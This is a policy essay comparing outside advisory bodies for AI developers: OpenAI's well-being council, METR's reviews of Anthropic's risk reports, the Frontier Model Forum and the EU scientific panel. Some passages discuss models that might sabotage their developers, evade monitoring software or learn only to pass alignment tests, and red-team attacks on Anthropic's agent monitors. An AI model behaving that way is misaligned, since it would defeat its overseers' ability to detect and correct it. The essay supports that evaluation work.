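OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company wrote that the members would advise it, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI, but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The announcement did not mention any duty for OpenAI to respond to the council's advice or any right for members to publish it.

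OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally. It says that some of them helped it decide which parental controls to build first and led it to soften the wording of the alerts parents get when a teenager seems to be in distress. There is no reason to doubt this, but a company can make small improvements like these without giving anything up.

Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had first met only the week before.

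In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode", and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it would go ahead anyway.

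In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes the company as saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". OpenAI also cited internal concerns and technical problems. Its age-estimation software had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would have let 12 million into erotic chats.

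The council probably did not cause the delay. OpenAI heard the advice in January and kept to its plan, which is the best evidence of what the advice achieved on its own. Adult mode had also been delayed several times before, and the faulty age checks were a strong reason to wait regardless of the council's view. Some OpenAI employees had raised similar concerns about compulsive use. Public embarrassment over the vote can't explain the delay, because the Journal reported the vote only afterwards.

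The council may still have helped. It had warned about minors, the problem the age checks had failed to solve, and staff who wanted to delay could cite eight outside experts who agreed with them. Internal messages from February might show whether anyone did. Without such evidence, the council deserves at most a small share of the credit.

In March, OpenAI said that adult mode was still coming, so the council had not changed the policy itself. The council may also have shrunk. Engadget counted eight members in March, but OpenAI's page listed six in June, with no explanation of the difference.

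In August 2026 OpenAI began training a model that went on to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems in mathematics. On 21 September it announced another outside group, the *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which helps it decide how to review and communicate such results. Mathematicians could well improve how OpenAI does this, but the decision whether to train or use such a model is separate and much more consequential.

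### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews what companies write about the risks. Although Anthropic did not appoint it as a standing panel, METR does much the same job by examining the company's reasoning from outside and saying where it disagrees.

Most of this work concerns Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. One section contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Because Claude is Anthropic's own model, this review is not external advice.

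METR gave its view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call misalignment risk low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also thought Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

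Anthropic largely set the scope of this review. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they could test the company's argument but not look for evidence it had left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering their conclusions.

Reading the internal version still mattered because the public report omitted some examples that the reviewers had seen. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion outsiders could not have reached from the published text.

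Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced better terms for later reviews. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promises a METR team access similar to an employee's and says that METR will publish its results. The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

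METR published its first findings under these terms on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what the new terms allow. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

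Anthropic redacted nothing while it had a veto, but redacted a great deal after giving the veto up. This is less suspicious given that the earlier reviewers had seen only a report, while the embedded team saw extensive internal data, much of which a rival could use. METR's greater access gave it a better basis for its judgement, but its readers could see a smaller share of that basis.

Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close to two the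 estimate was and how uncertain.

### What METR has changed

METR's clearest influence is on what Anthropic writes. The company says it edited its first pilot report in 2025 partly in response to reviews (Anthropic, 2025). In early 2026, METR reviewed the 11 February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and then a revised version it received on 3 March (METR, 2026).

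Another of Anthropic's February reports covered the risk from automated research. METR found that the report's argument did not support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and in May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This is good evidence of influence because readers can compare the text before and after the criticism, which is clearer evidence than most of the eight panels left.

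Examples of Anthropic delaying a model or stopping a training run because of METR are much harder to find, though Anthropic might have made such a decision privately. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But a company can fix a vulnerability without changing its plans, so this fits the usual pattern of hosts accepting advice that requires little of them.

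Anthropic has also made itself freer to disregard an unfavourable review. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, criticised the company for dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A finding that Anthropic could not rule out a danger might have had automatic consequences under the old commitment, but METR now has to rely more on persuasion.

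### The Frontier Model Forum's missing advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to GIFCT among frontier AI developers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others launched it in July 2023 to work together on safety. The Forum promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to guide its strategy. Reuters (2023) reported that the Forum repeated the promise that October, when it named Chris Meserole as its first director and announced a research fund of more than $10 million.

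The Frontier Model Forum's advisory board still did not exist in 2024. That year, the Forum's *Our mission* page referred in the future tense to a "global advisory board" with members from academia and civil society that would inform its work. By September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence, and the page described only the director and an operating board of representatives from the member companies, whose fees fund the Forum.

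The Frontier Model Forum almost certainly never formed the advisory board, at least not publicly. Its website lists other work, including a safety fund, an information-sharing programme and workstreams on biology, cyber attacks, nuclear risks and security. The Forum may also consult outsiders privately. If so, the public can't tell who they are or what they have advised, so their influence can't be assessed.

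A board might not have achieved much, since the advisers to IMI and GIFCT had little power over companies that could withhold money or leave, but it would at least have given outsiders a formal place to object.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that regulates AI companies by enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel for two-year terms, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

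The panel advises on how to evaluate models, which ones to class as posing "systemic" risk, and cross-border investigations. It can also adopt a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Under the Act, the Commission may then investigate, including by demanding documents from the developer. It can ultimately order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

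The panel can alert the Commission without waiting to be asked a question, but the Commission does not have to act on the alert, just as the FDA does not have to follow a committee's vote.

The Commission chose the members after a public call, using selection criteria required by the regulation that set up the panel (EUR-Lex). Members' declarations of interest are public, and members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). This restriction prevents AI providers from paying members, but it also excludes many of the people who know the newest models best, so the panel will depend on what the AI Office can get from developers.

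The panel is six months old, so it is too early to judge its influence. Its first real test will be an alert about a model that a large company has already released and wants to keep selling.

### How the arrangements score

The table shows how three of the arrangements score on the features that seemed to matter in the eight earlier cases. It leaves out the Frontier Model Forum's board, which does not exist.

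| Feature | OpenAI's council | METR at Anthropic | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the company lacks | Partly: psychology and child development | Partly: its own tests and attacks | Partly: outside expertise, but less access |
| Advice before the company commits itself | No, on adult mode | No, for the August risk report | Possible, but untested |
| A promise to obey | No | No | No, but the Commission can issue orders |
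| Outsiders who can punish a refusal | Only through publicity | Only through publicity | Yes, the Commission |
| Duty to respond | None announced | Revises reports in practice | The company answers to the regulator |
| Right to publish | None announced | Yes, with redactions | Alerts go to the regulator |

The EU panel has the strongest formal position because it advises a body that can penalize developers. METR has the best record so far, and it is the only one of the three that can both see a company's internal evidence and publish its conclusions. OpenAI's council ranks last.

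Pairing METR's access with the regulator the EU panel advises would come closest to the conditions of a drug trial. METR already gives that regulator, the AI Office, technical assistance, but neither has an agreed rule for what happens when evidence passes a threshold.

### Five changes that would follow

An evaluator with early access, who sees the plan for a model before training, can suggest different tests or safeguards while they are still easy to add. OpenAI could likewise have asked its council about erotica before Altman, its chief executive, announced it. By January he had promised it publicly, and withdrawing the promise would have been embarrassing. Anthropic's reviewers had a similar problem, because METR published its findings on the July models in October and November. Early access failed at Axon, where the ethics board had a year, so it cannot be the only change.

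Axon promised to consult its board on ethically difficult products and then decided for itself when to do so. A written list of decisions that require consultation would give a company less discretion. The list could include releasing a model that has crossed a danger threshold, using such a model inside the company, and opening a risky feature to people who might be minors. It should also include changes to the thresholds, since Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the August report. If the company skips a consultation, the panel should be free to say so publicly at once.

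Developers should have to give written reasons, by a deadline, when they reject a panel's advice. OpenAI told its council that it would go ahead but published no explanation. A rule requiring one would have made OpenAI say in January why it thought its age checks were good enough. The deadline should apply to the decision as well as the reply, because a company can reply and then leave a recommendation under assessment for a year, as Meta habitually does.

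METR's right to disclose that redactions happened is an improvement on a veto over publication. Companies could also narrow redactions by agreeing in advance on a short list of grounds for them and letting a neutral person with security clearance settle disputes. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025 when it asked METR to comment on whether the company's redactions were appropriate.

A regulator should receive the panel's unredacted advice at the same time as the developer. Developers would then have the same reason to be careful as clinical trial sponsors, whose files the FDA can request.

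Together these changes would resemble the charter of a trial monitoring committee. Suppose a developer and its evaluator agree before training that the developer will pause if the finished model evades its monitoring software in more than 5 of 100 tests. If the model evades it in 9, the evaluator only has to report the count, and the developer has to pause or defend breaking its own rule. Agreeing on a threshold would be hard because nobody knows which rate is dangerous, but it would be easier before the company has a valuable model waiting for release.

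The fixed list and the regulator seem the most valuable additions for METR's work, because METR already has access and publishes. OpenAI's council needs almost all of the additions, starting with a say before public announcements.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry that outsiders with access could leak details that help someone build a weapon or help a competitor catch up, or that they could be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

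METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codename (METR (2026)). Companies can further reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the evidence on their premises. Anthropic provides METR's team with company equipment and a workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) describes a secure on-site environment for METR and three other organisations, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and disclosure periods. Security therefore looks like a weak reason to refuse access.

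Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit evaluators' access. Anthropic's position is that evaluators can see the secrets and tell the public what they conclude. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on this approach. An accountant can give a verdict on confidential books because accounting has settled standards, but research on losing control of AI has none, and researchers can't tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment tests. If evaluators must rely on private judgement, other scientists cannot check it or develop better standards.

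METR's experience supports Cotra here. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to put it together. More reviewers would help most with evidence like this. Some of it has to stay secret, but publishing commercial material after six months or a year might be a reasonable compromise, because it becomes less valuable to rivals as the technology advances. A delay would do less to reduce the risk from information that could help someone make a weapon.

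### Speed of releases

Developers may object that they release models too often to wait for a committee, and the EU's experience would support that objection. The European Commission published the rules for its scientific panel in March 2025 and invited applications that June (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The members took their seats a year later.

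A standing team can move much faster than a body that has to assemble for each question. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, already have their equipment and permissions. A fixed list of decisions that need review would also limit how often the company had to ask. Monitoring committees similarly keep trials moving by scheduling their checks in advance. Some reviews would still cause delays of weeks, which a developer will find hard to accept if it thinks its rivals won't wait. Only a rule that covers all developers removes that problem.

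### Too few independent experts

Frontier developers often use the same outside organisations. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI has brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce alongside METR. METR relies on donations and reported about $71 million in commitments in its August 2026 funding update. Money is therefore probably a smaller obstacle for METR than finding people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer.

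Reliance on a few evaluators can affect their judgement. METR's staff need the companies' permission to do their work, and the companies give METR free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admitted that its relationships with the companies had shaped some of its choices. Companies had a "silent exit option", so a company's absence from such a report doesn't necessarily mean that nobody asked it to take part.

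Working for several rival developers may help an evaluator stay independent, because one that can lose a company's cooperation and still have four others is harder to pressure. Similarly, FDA committee members with ties to several companies seemed less biased than those with ties to one, though the comparison is loose because their ties were personal and financial.

Better tests would also reduce the need for scarce experts, because a competent engineer could rerun a test that only a few dozen people could have invented. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

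### Competition law

Companies that agree with their rivals to delay a product can break competition law, even if they have good reasons. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

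The suit threatens some kinds of advice much more than others. If a panel attached to the Frontier Model Forum told all the members to postpone their next models, it would be asking competitors to act together on the subject of the lawsuit. An adviser to one company, such as OpenAI's council, asks only that company to change its plans, and a developer that independently delays a product for its own published reasons has not made an agreement with a rival.

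Evaluators who work inside several companies could unintentionally carry one developer's plans to another, which might help the companies coordinate. METR's confidentiality rules reduce this risk because only the staff directly involved learn which company's unreleased model they are testing. The rules also make it harder for METR to compare companies publicly, which would be one of the main benefits of having the same evaluator at each company.

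The simplest way to avoid antitrust problems is to send advice to a regulator. If the EU's panel warned about several companies' models and the Commission ordered those companies to add the same safeguard, they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement among themselves. In the United States, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could confirm that developers may share an evaluator and publish common safety tests, as long as they decide separately when to release their models.
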